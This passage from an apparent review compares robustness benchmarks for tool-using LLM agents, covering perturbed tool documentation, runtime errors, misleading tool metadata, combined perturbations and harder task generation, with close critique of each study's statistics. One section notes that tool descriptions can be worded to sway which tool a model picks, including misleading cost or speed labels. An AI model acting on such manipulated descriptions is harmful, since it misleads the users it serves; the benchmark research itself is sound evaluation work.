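Changing a tool by hand can easily break something else. If a researcher renames `event_id` in `update_event` but not in the search results, the agent may not know which value to pass. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with ProEvolve, which represents the whole environment as a graph. The nodes are data fields, such as a user ID or an order ID. The edges are relations between fields, or tools that lead from one field to another, such as a tool that takes a user ID and returns that user's orders.

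For example, to add installment payments to an online shop, the program adds the installment plan to the graph, links it to the existing fields and adds a tool such as `get_installment_schedule`. A language model then updates the data, schemas and code to match, and tests check the result. Because all the parts come from the same graph, one change should reach everything that depends on it.

The researchers started with one shop that had 51 tools and made 50 sequences from it. Each sequence has four versions of the shop: the original, one with new capabilities, one with shortcuts between existing data, and one with some capabilities removed. This gives 200 versions, though the count appears to include the original shop 50 times. Each version has 15 tasks, or 3,000 in total. The researchers report that 96% of the versions had no defects in the tools' code.

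The score is the share of steps that the agent completes:

| Model | Original | Capabilities added | Shortcuts added | Capabilities removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

GPT-5 made an average of 8.1 tool calls in the original shop and 20.6 after the removals. The researchers attribute the increase to repeated calls to tools that no longer worked.

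The program generates new tasks for every version, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of each change, although Li, Xie and colleagues describe them as counterfactual measurements of it. GPT-5's 21-point gain with shortcuts could come from the shortcuts, from easier tasks or from both.

MCPEvol-Bench has the opposite weakness, since it keeps the same tasks but they may no longer fit the changed servers. It would be better to combine the two designs by using the graph to find tasks that remain solvable after a change, and testing agents on those tasks before and after it.

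ProEvolve also tested the effect of outdated experience more directly, by giving agents either a full record or a summary of their earlier interactions. Most models then made fewer tool calls but completed no more of the task, and often less, but DeepSeek improved with both. Claude improved with the full record but got worse with the summary, possibly because the summary made tools that no longer existed sound available.

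### How bad real documentation is

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for defects in the descriptions of 10,831 public MCP servers, which they collected in March 2025. A language model compared each description with the tool's code. Some of the most common defects were:

| Defect | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name that other tools also use | 7,894 | 73% |
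| Confusing description of what the tool does | 3,572 | 33% |
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 | 32% |
| No description of the returned values | 3,093 | 29% |
| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 | 27% |
| No description of a parameter | 1,285 | 12% |

These counts are approximate because gpt-4o-mini, the small model that found the defects, can misread code. The 73% figure is also less serious than it sounds, because two servers can both have a tool called `read_file` without causing trouble unless an agent loads both and the harness doesn't distinguish them. Wrong parameter meanings are more serious because the agent may have no reason to doubt them.

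To find out which defects matter, the researchers wrote good and bad descriptions for ten types of server and gave gpt-4o-mini 1,000 requests. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, so that the model had to choose by description:

| Quality of the description | Selected when good | Selected when poor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear about what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
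| Accurate | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Complete | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Concise | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

Complete information raised the selection rate by 5.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about 70%. The increase was larger for detailed requests (8.3 points) than for very short ones (3.6 points). The paper prints these differences with percent signs, but they are percentage points.

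However, the competing tools had identical code, so the model couldn't choose a wrong one. The experiment shows that descriptions influence which tool a model selects, but it doesn't show that poor descriptions make tasks fail. A missing description of a tool's output, for example, might do most harm after selection, when the agent has to interpret the result.

### Wording that sways the choice

In a second experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues collected ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and rewrote the description of one server in each group to meet their standard. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Rates for the groups ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

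The 20% baseline assumes all five servers were equally likely to be chosen before the rewriting. Some may have started with much better descriptions, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. But it is unlikely to be close to zero, since the rewritten server did so well in all ten groups.

Models' sensitivity to tool descriptions is useful when a better description reflects a better tool, but a developer can also write an attractive description for a poor one. Misleading labels about cost or speed could exploit the same sensitivity.

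In tests of weaker documentation, shortening only the correct tool's description may make a distractor more attractive by comparison. The result then combines the effect of missing information with the effect of uneven wording. Weakening every tool's documentation to the same degree would avoid this. A separate version that improves only the distractors' descriptions would measure the effect of wording on its own.

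### Can't developers just fix the documentation?

One objection to all these tests is that developers control their own documentation. A company that notices a vague description can rewrite it in a few minutes, which is easier than finding a model that works well despite it.

The objection is mostly right for tools that a company writes itself, because its developers would learn more from testing agents with the actual documentation. If deleting a sentence from the documentation lowers the score, they mainly learn that they should keep that sentence.

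The objection is much weaker for third-party tools, because the agent's developer doesn't write their descriptions and the tools can change without warning. The developer can install and keep using one version of a server, and write better descriptions for it. But Liu, Hu and colleagues found that old versions often stop working as web addresses and other software change. A developer also can't prevent changes to a server that somebody else hosts.

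We still don't know how often deployed agents run into these problems. The survey of defects gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a popular server, and its data are more than a year and a half old. MCPEvol-Bench leaves out servers that require access keys, which it describes as usually maintained by companies or institutions and updated more often. Those servers might have better documentation than average, but their tools may also change faster.

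The most realistic variants for agents that use third-party tools would include common documentation defects, such as wrong parameter meanings and missing descriptions of results, and keep the tools' real error messages. Random tool names are a poorer choice because they aren't among the 18 kinds of defect in the survey, and even GPT-4 coped with them. For wrong parameter meanings, researchers should also record whether the tool returned an error, because ignoring a clear correction is a different problem from never receiving any sign of a mistake.

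## Testing several perturbations together

The results so far come from studies with different tasks, models, harnesses and graders, so we can't use them to rank the perturbations. If typos lower one set of models' scores by 8 points and extra tools lower another set's by 12, the difference could come from the models. A fair ranking requires applying each perturbation to the same seeds, with the same models and grader, and measuring every drop in score on the same scale. Even then, there is no natural way to decide how many typos are equivalent to a given number of extra tools.

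The combined effect of two perturbations may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one variant removes the date format from the calendar assistant's documentation, but the search results still show it. Another variant removes the date from the search results but keeps the format in the documentation. An agent can solve either variant, but it has to guess the format when both changes are applied. If two perturbations make an agent fail the same tasks, though, applying both may do no more harm than applying one.

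### AgentRobustBench

Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench from 199 single-turn tasks: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from BFCL, and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. They applied 22 types of perturbation, which gave 3,522 variants.

The researchers linked each type of perturbation to a published study or to a bug report from software used with agents. In one report, a user's typo ended up in the name of a tool and crashed the program. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent software froze. These reports show that such faults happen, but not how often. The researchers acknowledge that four of the types don't exactly match any single report.

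The 21 models had an average clean score of 66%. Most were small open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the only proprietary one was OpenAI's o4-mini.

Zhou and colleagues sort the perturbations into four classes named after parts of a decision process: observation, action, reward and transition. In plainer terms, these are changes to wording, added tools, misleading metadata and runtime errors. The average drops for the 21 models, in percentage points, were:

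| Class | Average drop | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 2.7 | Typos 7.7; reworded request 2.1; reworded parameter descriptions 0.7; reworded tool descriptions 0.3 |
| Added tools | 15.0 | Tools with the same name as the right one 17.0; related tools 8.5 |
| Misleading metadata | 40.8 | Suggestive names 35.7; neutral names 25.7; abbreviated names 55 |
| One runtime error | 29.3 | Rejected credentials 49.0; rate limit 43.4; changed schema 30.5; server error 23.3; timeout 15.0; unreadable response 14.3 |

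Every model lost less than 5 points from the wording changes, and most lost 10 to 20 from the added tools. But some of the most useful comparisons are between individual perturbations, which these class averages don't show. Typos, for example, lowered scores almost as much as adding related tools did.

The 95% interval for each model's drop is about ±7 points, so none of the 21 models' losses from wording is distinguishable from zero. These intervals appear to treat the seeds and variants as independent, and a paired calculation would probably narrow them. Typos lowered every model's score, so their effect is probably real.

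Another problem is that the baseline, the clean score, includes ToolEyes tasks, which have no variants with same-name tools or misleading metadata. If o4-mini solved all 51 of them, its clean score on the other 148 tasks would be 61% instead of 71%, and its drops for those perturbations would be about ten points too large. If the ToolEyes tasks were unusually hard, the drops would be too small, which could also explain why MUA-RL-32B seemed to improve when a second tool had the same name as the right one.

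### What the misleading metadata tests

The largest drops come from variants that give the model two nearly identical tools. In the ordinary version, the user states a preference, such as "Please use a cost-effective option", and the tool descriptions list each one's cost or speed. The wrong tool may have a name ending in a label such as `_Budget` or `_Fast`, even though its description contradicts that label.

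This perturbation differs from the others because the added wish creates a new task, in which the model must compare the tools as well as fulfil the original request. A model that solved 66% of the original tasks and then chose between the two tools at random would score 33%. The models averaged about 41% with neutral names and 31% with suggestive ones, so they did somewhat better than chance only with neutral names.

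The abbreviated versions are much harder to defend. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil. The original tool, `country_info.capital`, is still available, but the answer key now requires a new tool, `cou_info.cap`. The user expressed no preference about cost or speed, so the original tool seems a good choice. Zhou and colleagues describe choosing it as name bias. All 21 models scored below 22% on these versions, and o4-mini scored about 11%.

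Without the abbreviated versions, the average drop for misleading metadata is about 31 points instead of 41, close to the drop for runtime errors. o4-mini's drop shrinks from 33 points to 13, the smallest of any model.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool's clean score was 71% with 8 billion parameters and 78% with 32 billion, but the larger version lost more points to misleading metadata (51 rather than 43) and to runtime errors (40 rather than 30). Qwen3-32B lost less than Qwen3-8B from misleading metadata but more from runtime errors. These results are little evidence about much larger models, and o4-mini's results suggest that stronger models may do better.

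### When retrying is the wrong response

The runtime tests replace the first tool result with an error and pass the model only if its next response makes the correct call. Retrying makes sense after a timeout. But the errors also include invalid or expired credentials, where telling the user may be more sensible than repeating the call, and an exceeded per-minute limit, where the agent should normally wait.

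These two errors caused the largest losses. Without them, the average drop for runtime errors is 21 points instead of 29, and o4-mini's is 10 instead of 28. Much of the apparent weakness may therefore come from a disagreement about what the agent should do.

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) handles this better by deciding in advance what recovery requires. In some episodes the agent can retry, in others it must switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest the task can't be completed and the agent should stop. The paper leaves these impossible episodes out of its scores because the original graders don't reward stopping.

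Across seven models and ten sets of tasks from τ²-Bench, two extensions of it and BFCL, scores fell in 69 of the 70 comparisons, by up to 46.7 points. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 solved about 90% of the telecom tasks without errors, but lost about 20 points when errors were added. However, these tests are severe, since most calls have a 40% chance of a fault, with up to five faults per task. In the Princeton reliability study, where agents saw errors on only about 2% of calls, most models lost almost nothing. Whether runtime errors do more harm than typos therefore depends on how many errors the agent encounters.

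### Training on perturbed tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether practice makes a model more robust. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, rewarding it for choosing the right tool and filling in the right values. Their training data consisted of 3,905 tasks with changed wording, added tools or misleading metadata, but no runtime errors. They compared the result with a public model that had the same training on clean tasks:

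| | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on perturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Drop from wording | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Drop from added tools | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Drop from misleading metadata | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Drop from runtime errors | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The new training closed about a quarter of the gap for misleading metadata and 27% of the gap for runtime errors, without lowering the clean score. It did not narrow the gap for added tools, even though the training data included them.

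Some of the improvement on tasks with misleading metadata came from training on such tasks. In a further experiment, training on only wording changes and added tools raised accuracy on these tasks from 18.8% to 23.0%. Training on a set of the same size that also included misleading metadata raised it to 30.3%.

The improvement with runtime errors is more surprising because the model had never practiced handling them. It seems to have improved because it gave up less often. Among 1,194 tasks with an error, failures without any new tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to be more persistent.

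Retrying a call is useful after a brief timeout but not after every error, and it could be dangerous if the first call went through and the agent repeated a payment. For errors that are safe to retry, a developer could instead have the harness repeat the call automatically. The experiment is encouraging evidence that some robustness transfers, but it used one small model and apparently one training run per condition. The statistical tests account for variation between tasks but not between training runs.

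### ToolRobustBench

ToolRobustBench (August 2026) is more controlled because it uses the same 48 seeds for every perturbation. Zheng and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model attempted every seed once for each of four perturbation families, then once for each of 14 variant types at each of three strengths, for a total of 7 × (4 × 48 + 14 × 3 × 48) = 15,456 instances.

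The four families change the tool documentation, the user's request, the results that tools return, and the runtime feedback, such as a timeout or a partly completed call. The average clean score was 97.9%. The average success rates with perturbations were:

| What changes | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| User's request | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
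| Runtime feedback | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 68.8% |
| Tool results | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% | 45.5% |

The ranking of perturbations by harm depends partly on their strength. Changes to the request and to the runtime feedback do about equally little harm at light strength and equally great harm at heavy strength, but changes to the runtime feedback do much more harm at medium strength. A heavily changed request is also not necessarily equivalent to a heavily changed tool name.

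Changing the tool results lowered every model's score the most. Part of the drop comes from variants that remove evidence, many of which may be unsolvable. Without these variants, the average for tool results rises to about 56%, which is still the lowest of the four.

Another type of perturbation only renames, reorders or regroups the fields in a result, yet the success rate was 46%. Most agents in the Princeton study, however, handled renamed fields well on τ-bench. One possible reason is that in ToolRobustBench the model must recover the original result, while a τ-bench agent only has to use the values to complete the task. A model that interpreted the renamed fields correctly but copied their new names might therefore fail on ToolRobustBench.

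### Why the rankings differ

Here are the average drops from the two benchmarks side by side:

| Perturbation | AgentRobustBench | ToolRobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tool documentation | Under 1 point | 6 points |
| Changed request | 5 points | 21 points |
| Added tools | 15 points | Not tested |
| Misleading metadata | 41 points | Not tested |
| Runtime errors | 29 points | 29 points |
| Changed tool results | Not tested | 52 points |

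Modest changes to documentation do the least harm across the benchmarks. Results for changes to requests differ because AgentRobustBench tests only typos and faithful paraphrases, while ToolRobustBench also uses vague details, distractions and contradictions. Light versions of ToolRobustBench's request changes lower scores by only about two points.

Runtime errors lower scores by 29 points in both benchmarks, but the match is a coincidence because the benchmarks measure different things. AgentRobustBench tests whether a model repeats the right call after one error. ToolRobustBench tests whether the model can judge if the call succeeded, whether to retry, what kind of failure occurred and which result to keep, and all the applicable answers must be right. Models were right about retrying 95% of the time but about the final result only 74% of the time. Clean scores are also lower in AgentRobustBench,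 so the same drop is a larger share of the clean score there (about 44%) than in ToolRobustBench (about 30%).

Runtime errors and damaged results put the four main ways of making benchmarks harder in perspective. Faithful rewording of requests or documentation does much less harm than either, and adding a few related tools falls in between. Neither benchmark has a separate test of long context, so they can't tell us where it belongs. Studies of agents on longer tasks don't settle the order either:

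- The five AgentNoiseBench models listed earlier all lost more from tool noise than from user noise on τ²-Bench, which fits ToolRobustBench's ranking.
- *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has the opposite order. With two models, changes such as synonyms, paraphrases and distractors lowered reliability by 8.8%, while the most harmful runtime fault, rate limiting, lowered it by only 2.5%.
- In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues found different weaknesses in two benchmarks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did by far the most harm. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, the harm was more evenly spread, and incorrect procedures were slightly worse than the other changes.

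Xu and colleagues used the same five models for both rankings, so a change of models can't explain the difference. The tasks could explain it, but chance may also have played a part because each benchmark had only 25 tasks.

They also compared several changes to tool documentation for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. False descriptions lowered its success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3. They suggest that false descriptions do more harm because the model gets no error message. This explanation makes sense and fits GPT-4's trouble with swapped tool names in RoTBench. But the drops are net losses of four tasks out of 19 and one out of 23, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

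### Tracing a failure to its source

A low score doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. Suppose the calendar assistant calls `update_reminder` instead of `update_event` and passes a reminder's id. A grader could report a wrong argument, but the agent's first mistake was choosing the wrong tool.

Zheng and colleagues try to find the earliest mistake by dividing a tool call into four stages: choosing a tool, understanding its documentation, filling in the arguments, and interpreting the result or error. A program first labels the visible error. It then checks whether an earlier error could have caused the visible one, given the kind of perturbation, and assigns the failure to the earliest stage that could explain it.

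| What changes | Failures | Visible error traced to an earlier cause | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 247 | 35.2% | Wrong tool (89.1%) |
| User's request | 917 | 10.8% | Wrong tool (89.9%) |
| Tool results | 2,198 | 0.3% | Wrong argument (91.7%) |
| Runtime feedback | 944 | 63.8% | Runtime failure (97.6%) |

The results for requests are useful because a developer might otherwise try to fix the arguments. In a small test, giving GPT-5.4-mini step-by-step instructions for filling in arguments left its score at 21 out of 30. For renamed tools, showing a clear alias beside each changed name raised the score from 21 to 30 out of 30. This improvement isn't surprising, because the alias largely undoes the perturbation.

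The method is partly circular, because the program uses a list of expected errors for each perturbation to identify where a failure began. To check the labels, Zheng and colleagues asked whether correcting the identified mistake would have made each of 98 failed attempts succeed. It would have for 71, but 48 of those had only one recorded error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 attempts in which one error seemed to cause another are more informative, and correcting the earlier error would have fixed 23 of them. Correcting the identified mistake would have fixed none of the 22 attempts with several independent errors.

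The labels are therefore a reasonable guide to which transcripts to read first, but they can't replace reading them. For example, a failure labeled "selection" may be a response that hit a token limit, as in ToolBottleneckBench.

### Combining two perturbations

Zheng and colleagues also applied perturbations in pairs. They tested five combinations at medium and heavy strength:

- vaguer tool descriptions and a distracting request
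- tools that look more alike and competing answers in the results
- renamed tools and a service that is unavailable
- a contradictory request and competing answers in the results
- a request with vague or missing details and inconsistent runtime feedback

They left out pairs that no model could handle. They also left out many pairs that combined a damaged result with a runtime error, because the error could replace the result. Each model attempted 16 tasks for each pair at each strength.

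A mixture of two perturbations should usually be harder than either one alone, even if they don't interact. To see how much harder, let C be the clean score and V₁ and V₂ the scores with each perturbation alone. If the perturbations cause failures independently among the tasks the model can normally solve, the expected score with both is:

V₁ × V₂ / C

Applying this formula to the averages gives a rough comparison:

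| Strength | Less harmful perturbation alone | More harmful perturbation alone | Expected with both | Actual with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 89% | 62% | 56% | 45% |
| Heavy | 72% | 29% | 22% | 20% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasize that combined scores were usually lower than the score for the more harmful perturbation alone, and conclude that testing perturbations separately can't predict their combined effect. That conclusion seems too strong for the heavy variants, where the simple formula comes within two points of the combined score. At medium strength, the combined score was 11 points lower than expected, which is better evidence that the perturbations made each other more harmful.

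The formula may be slightly too pessimistic, because some tasks are vulnerable to many changes. In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues found moderate correlations of about 0.4 between the losses from different perturbations. If failures overlap in this way, the expected combined score would be higher, which would make the shortfall at medium strength larger.

The worst interactions combined competing answers in a tool's results with either similar tools or a contradictory request. This is plausible because an agent unsure about the request may rely on the result to resolve its doubts. If the calendar assistant doesn't know which appointment the user means, it can use a search to decide, unless the search returns two plausible appointments.

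Some combinations of perturbations seemed easier than the more harmful perturbation alone. Scores were 11.4 points higher when heavy versions of vague descriptions and distracting requests were combined, and 7.7 points higher when medium versions of incomplete requests and inconsistent feedback were combined. Adding a perturbation can help if it produces a clear warning that something is wrong. Also, when scores are already close to zero, a second perturbation can't lower them much, so chance can easily make the combination score higher.

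The comparisons are also imperfect because the mixtures use only some of the tasks and versions included in the single-perturbation averages. With 16 tasks, one model's score has a margin of error of roughly 20 to 24 points. Even averages over all seven models have a margin of at least 7 to 9 points per pair, so the 7.7-point gain could easily be noise.

Zhou and colleagues report one test that combines perturbations. The public 3-billion-parameter model trained on clean tasks scored 6.9% with misleading metadata, and its score didn't change when they added typos. This doesn't show that typos are harmless in combination. The 6.9% matches the model's score on one of the abbreviated versions. If the test used that version, the model was already failing nearly every task before the typos were added, so its score had little room to fall.

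A better test would run the same seeds clean, with each perturbation alone, and with both. Researchers would need to check separately that the combined variants are solvable, because each perturbation might remove the agent's only way of recovering from the other. Measuring the interaction would also take more tasks than measuring a single drop in score. If the four scores were independent and each had a standard error of 3 points, the simple interaction C − V₁ − V₂ + V₁₂, where V₁₂ is the score with both, would have a standard error of 6 points. Matching results by seed would usually reduce this, but testing every pair of perturbations would still take many runs, so it makes more sense to start with combinations that users are likely to meet, such as a hurried request to an agent with a long tool list.

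## What harder variants do for a saturated benchmark

When a benchmark is saturated, top scores have little room to rise, the leading models score about the same, and the ranking usually no longer helps anyone choose an agent. Harder variants normally lower the top scores and so make room for improvement, but some of the strongest models in ToolBottleneckBench lost nothing when their tool list grew from 8 to 128 tools. Points lost on unsolvable variants don't count as room for improvement either, because no agent can win them back. The evidence that harder variants separate the leading models again or restore a useful ranking is much weaker.

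### When every score falls together

Let C_A and C_B be the clean scores of two models, and D_A and D_B their drops. The gap between the models on the variants is:

V_A − V_B = (C_A − C_B) − (D_A − D_B)

Models score nearly the same on the clean tasks of a saturated benchmark, so harder variants separate them only if their scores drop by different amounts, which often doesn't happen. In AgentNoiseBench, user noise lowered the scores of both Qwen3-Max (87% on the clean tasks) and GPT-5.2 (81%) by nine points, so Qwen3-Max's lead stayed at six points.

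A harder variant that lowers every model's score equally can even make models harder to tell apart, because scores near 50% are noisier than scores near 100%. Suppose two models solve 98% and 95% of 114 tasks. If we treat their results as independent, the three-point gap has a standard error of 2.4 points. If a perturbation then lowers both scores by 40 points, the gap is still three points but its standard error rises to 6.6.

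Tool noise did change the order of the models in AgentNoiseBench. Qwen3-Max fell to 56% and GPT-5.2 only to 61%, as we'd expect if the noise exposed a weakness that the clean tasks had hidden. But the noise also narrowed the range of scores among the five models listed earlier, from 17 points on the clean tasks to five, so a small difference was enough to change the order.

With about 70 tasks and four attempts at each, the five-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points if the four attempts are independent, and about 16 if they always have the same result. The swing from six points ahead to five behind has a margin of 10 to 20 points. A task-by-task comparison might narrow these margins, but the averages alone are a poor reason to prefer GPT-5.2.

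Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) has results for more models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, injected random noise into τ²-Bench and VitaBench to make two harder tests, τ²-Noise and Vita-Noise:

| Model | τ²-Bench | τ²-Noise | VitaBench | Vita-Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 57.3% | 31.5% | 20.8% |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | 88.2% | 67.1% | 29.3% | 20.5% |
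| GLM-4.7 | 87.4% | 66.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.4% | 59.4% | 28.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 65.0% | 24.3% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.6% | 64.1% | 24.0% | 14.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.3% | 63.1% | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.3% | 44.3% | 14.5% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro falls from first on τ²-Bench to seventh on τ²-Noise, but its clean score comes from an outside report and may not be comparable. Meituan had replaced the simulated customer and corrected 19 airline tasks, while the clean averages of all seven rival models rely at least partly on scores that others published, perhaps without those changes. On VitaBench, where Meituan appears to have run every model itself, noise changed the ranking only by swapping the bottom two models.

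The gap between the best and fifth-best models also shrank, from 10.1 points on τ²-Bench to 4.0 on τ²-Noise.

If a ranking predicts real use, it should at least be similar on different service benchmarks. The clean rankings on τ²-Bench and VitaBench agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The two noisy rankings barely agree (0.19), and Gemini comes first on one and seventh on the other. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the borrowed clean scores also complicate the comparison. But if the noisy tests measured general robustness, we'd expect their rankings to agree better than this. A direct test would compare the noisy rankings with how the same agents perform for real users.

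### Writing harder tasks instead

The alternative is to make the task itself harder. This loses the matched comparison between seed and variant, but the new tasks can cover skills that the old ones missed.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, did this for τ²-Bench. The usual way to write a task is to invent a scenario and then work out the tool calls it needs. Their method, TASTE, starts with the calls. A simple statistical model chooses each tool on the basis of the two before it:

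P(tool) ∝ (S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ)^T

S⁺ is a smoothed estimate of how often the tool follows those two in sequences that a language model judged plausible, and S⁻ is the same estimate for implausible sequences. λ determines how much the implausible sequences count, and T controls how strongly the model favors the best-scoring tools. For example, the model soon becomes unlikely to change a reservation after canceling it. On airline tasks, 86.7% of the resulting sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when a program picked tools at random.

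The program draws 2,000 sequences for each domain, groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. A language model then writes a customer, a request and database records to fit each sequence. A verifier agent must solve the task, given the correct calls in shuffled order with some arguments missing. Finally, a model makes the customer vaguer and less cooperative and adds decoys, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. The verifier then checks the task again. Generating all 278 tasks cost $725.

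The result is τ^c-Bench. With Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer, six agents scored as follows on a corrected version of the τ²-Bench tasks and on the new ones:

| Agent | Airline, old → new | Retail, old → new | Telecom, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 21% | 79% → 36% | 35% → 27% |
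| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Qwen-32B | 50% → 13% | 48% → 27% | 40% → 38% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |

(The paper's abstract has Gemini 3 Flash falling as low as 28%, but that is the share of airline tasks it solved three times out of three. Its lowest single-attempt score is 34%.)

The new airline tasks separate models that tied on the old ones, as a harder benchmark should. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 72% on the old tasks, but their scores on the new ones are 30 points apart. That gap is too large to be chance, even with 50 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had also served as the verifier, which should have favored it.

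But the new ranking depends on which model simulates the customer. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 49% to 34% when Gemini was the customer, and lost by 34% to 56% when GPT-5.2 was. Each agent did better with the other model as its customer. On the old tasks, Gemini 3 Flash was ahead with either customer. Making the customer vague and uncooperative may have made the simulator's behavior matter more, so a new benchmark of this type should be run with several simulators before anyone relies on its ranking.

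The tasks seem mostly sound. Keren and colleagues read all 15 tasks that no agent had solved and judged them all valid. They report that the verifier's precision was 1.0 for airline and 0.97 for retail, but their test of it is less reassuring than those figures suggest. The retail figure implies that the verifier passed about two of the nine faulty tasks in the sample. Precision was high mainly because faulty tasks were rare, and it would be lower for a generator that made more mistakes.

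*Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou et al., 2025) takes a freer approach with the GAIA questions. In its system, TRACE, one agent studies a seed question and suggests ways to make it harder. A second agent follows a suggestion with real tools, records each step, and writes a new question whose answer it has just found. A third repeats the steps and checks the logic. In one example, the seed task is to find the volume of a fish bag calculated in a student paper about feeding a dragon. The evolved task is to work out how much fish fits in containers made from five square meters of metal, which takes calculus and programming as well as search.

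The share of questions each model answered correctly fell in both rounds:

| Model | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.5% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.8% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |

The reported percentages are consistent with 165 questions in the original set, 73 in round 1 and 69 in round 2. By the last round, the best model answered only four more questions correctly than the worst. Top agents already exceeded 90% on GAIA, but Guo, Zhou and colleagues tested models that had solved less than half of it, so we can't tell from their results whether the new questions would distinguish between the top agents.

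TRACE also rejects any question that a separate solver can reliably answer without seeing the recorded steps. This removes easy questions but would keep impossible ones. Repeating the steps shows that the recorded answer is reproducible, but the question as worded could still have other answers. The same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, wrote and validated the questions, so it could miss ambiguities in its own wording.

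*EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used agents' failures to decide what to test next. Eight models wrote 48 cybersecurity tasks and attempted them all from a command line. Judge models then read the attempts and identified where they went wrong. One agent had split its setup across several runs, overlooking that each run reset the state. A task in the next round therefore required the whole setup in a single request.

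The three models that had written the hardest tasks used these diagnoses to write 18 more. Compared with the same models' first 18 tasks, the average score fell from 4.07 to 3.59 out of 10, and the share of tasks solved three times out of three fell from 10.4% to 6.3%. All eight agents scored lower, but they faced the same tasks, so their results aren't independent. If tasks differ in average score by a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two sets of 18 has a standard error of about 0.7, which is more than the drop. But choosing the writers of the hardest first-round tasks probably made the baseline unusually hard, so the diagnoses may have added more difficulty than the drop suggests.

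The next table gives the gap between the best and worst models in each test, in percentage points. The figures for τ^c-Bench are those with Gemini as the customer:

| Harder test | Models | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ^c-Bench airline | 6 | 23 | 51 |
| τ^c-Bench retail | 6 | 45 | 32 |
| τ^c-Bench telecom | 6 | 55 | 45 |
| TRACE, round 2 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| EvoProbe | 8 | 32 | 29 |
| τ²-Noise | 8 | 31 | 23 |
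| Vita-Noise | 8 | 19 | 14 |

The gap widened in only one of the seven. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, it stayed the same on τ^c-Bench's airline tasks and narrowed in the other two domains. This is partly because weak models have fewer points to lose. A lower average is not enough, and the developers of a harder test should also report the gaps between the leading models before and after the change, with margins of error.

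### How long the difficulty lasts

A program that generates variants can also generate training data. Meituan did both. It trained LongCat with reinforcement learning in simulated environments, adding noise to users' requests and tool results, and made the noise harder as the model coped better. A comparison of training methods shows how much this helped:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
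|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 78.8% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| τ²-Noise | 58.8% | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| VitaBench | 10.0% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Vita-Noise | 6.3% | 13.3% | 20.5% |

Ordinary training raised the clean τ²-Bench score by 8.3 points but the noisy score by only 3.4, so the gap between them grew from 20 to 25 points. Training with noise brought the gap back to 21. On VitaBench, noise training cut the gap from 15 points to 9. After one round of training, the noisy tests were still much harder than the clean ones.

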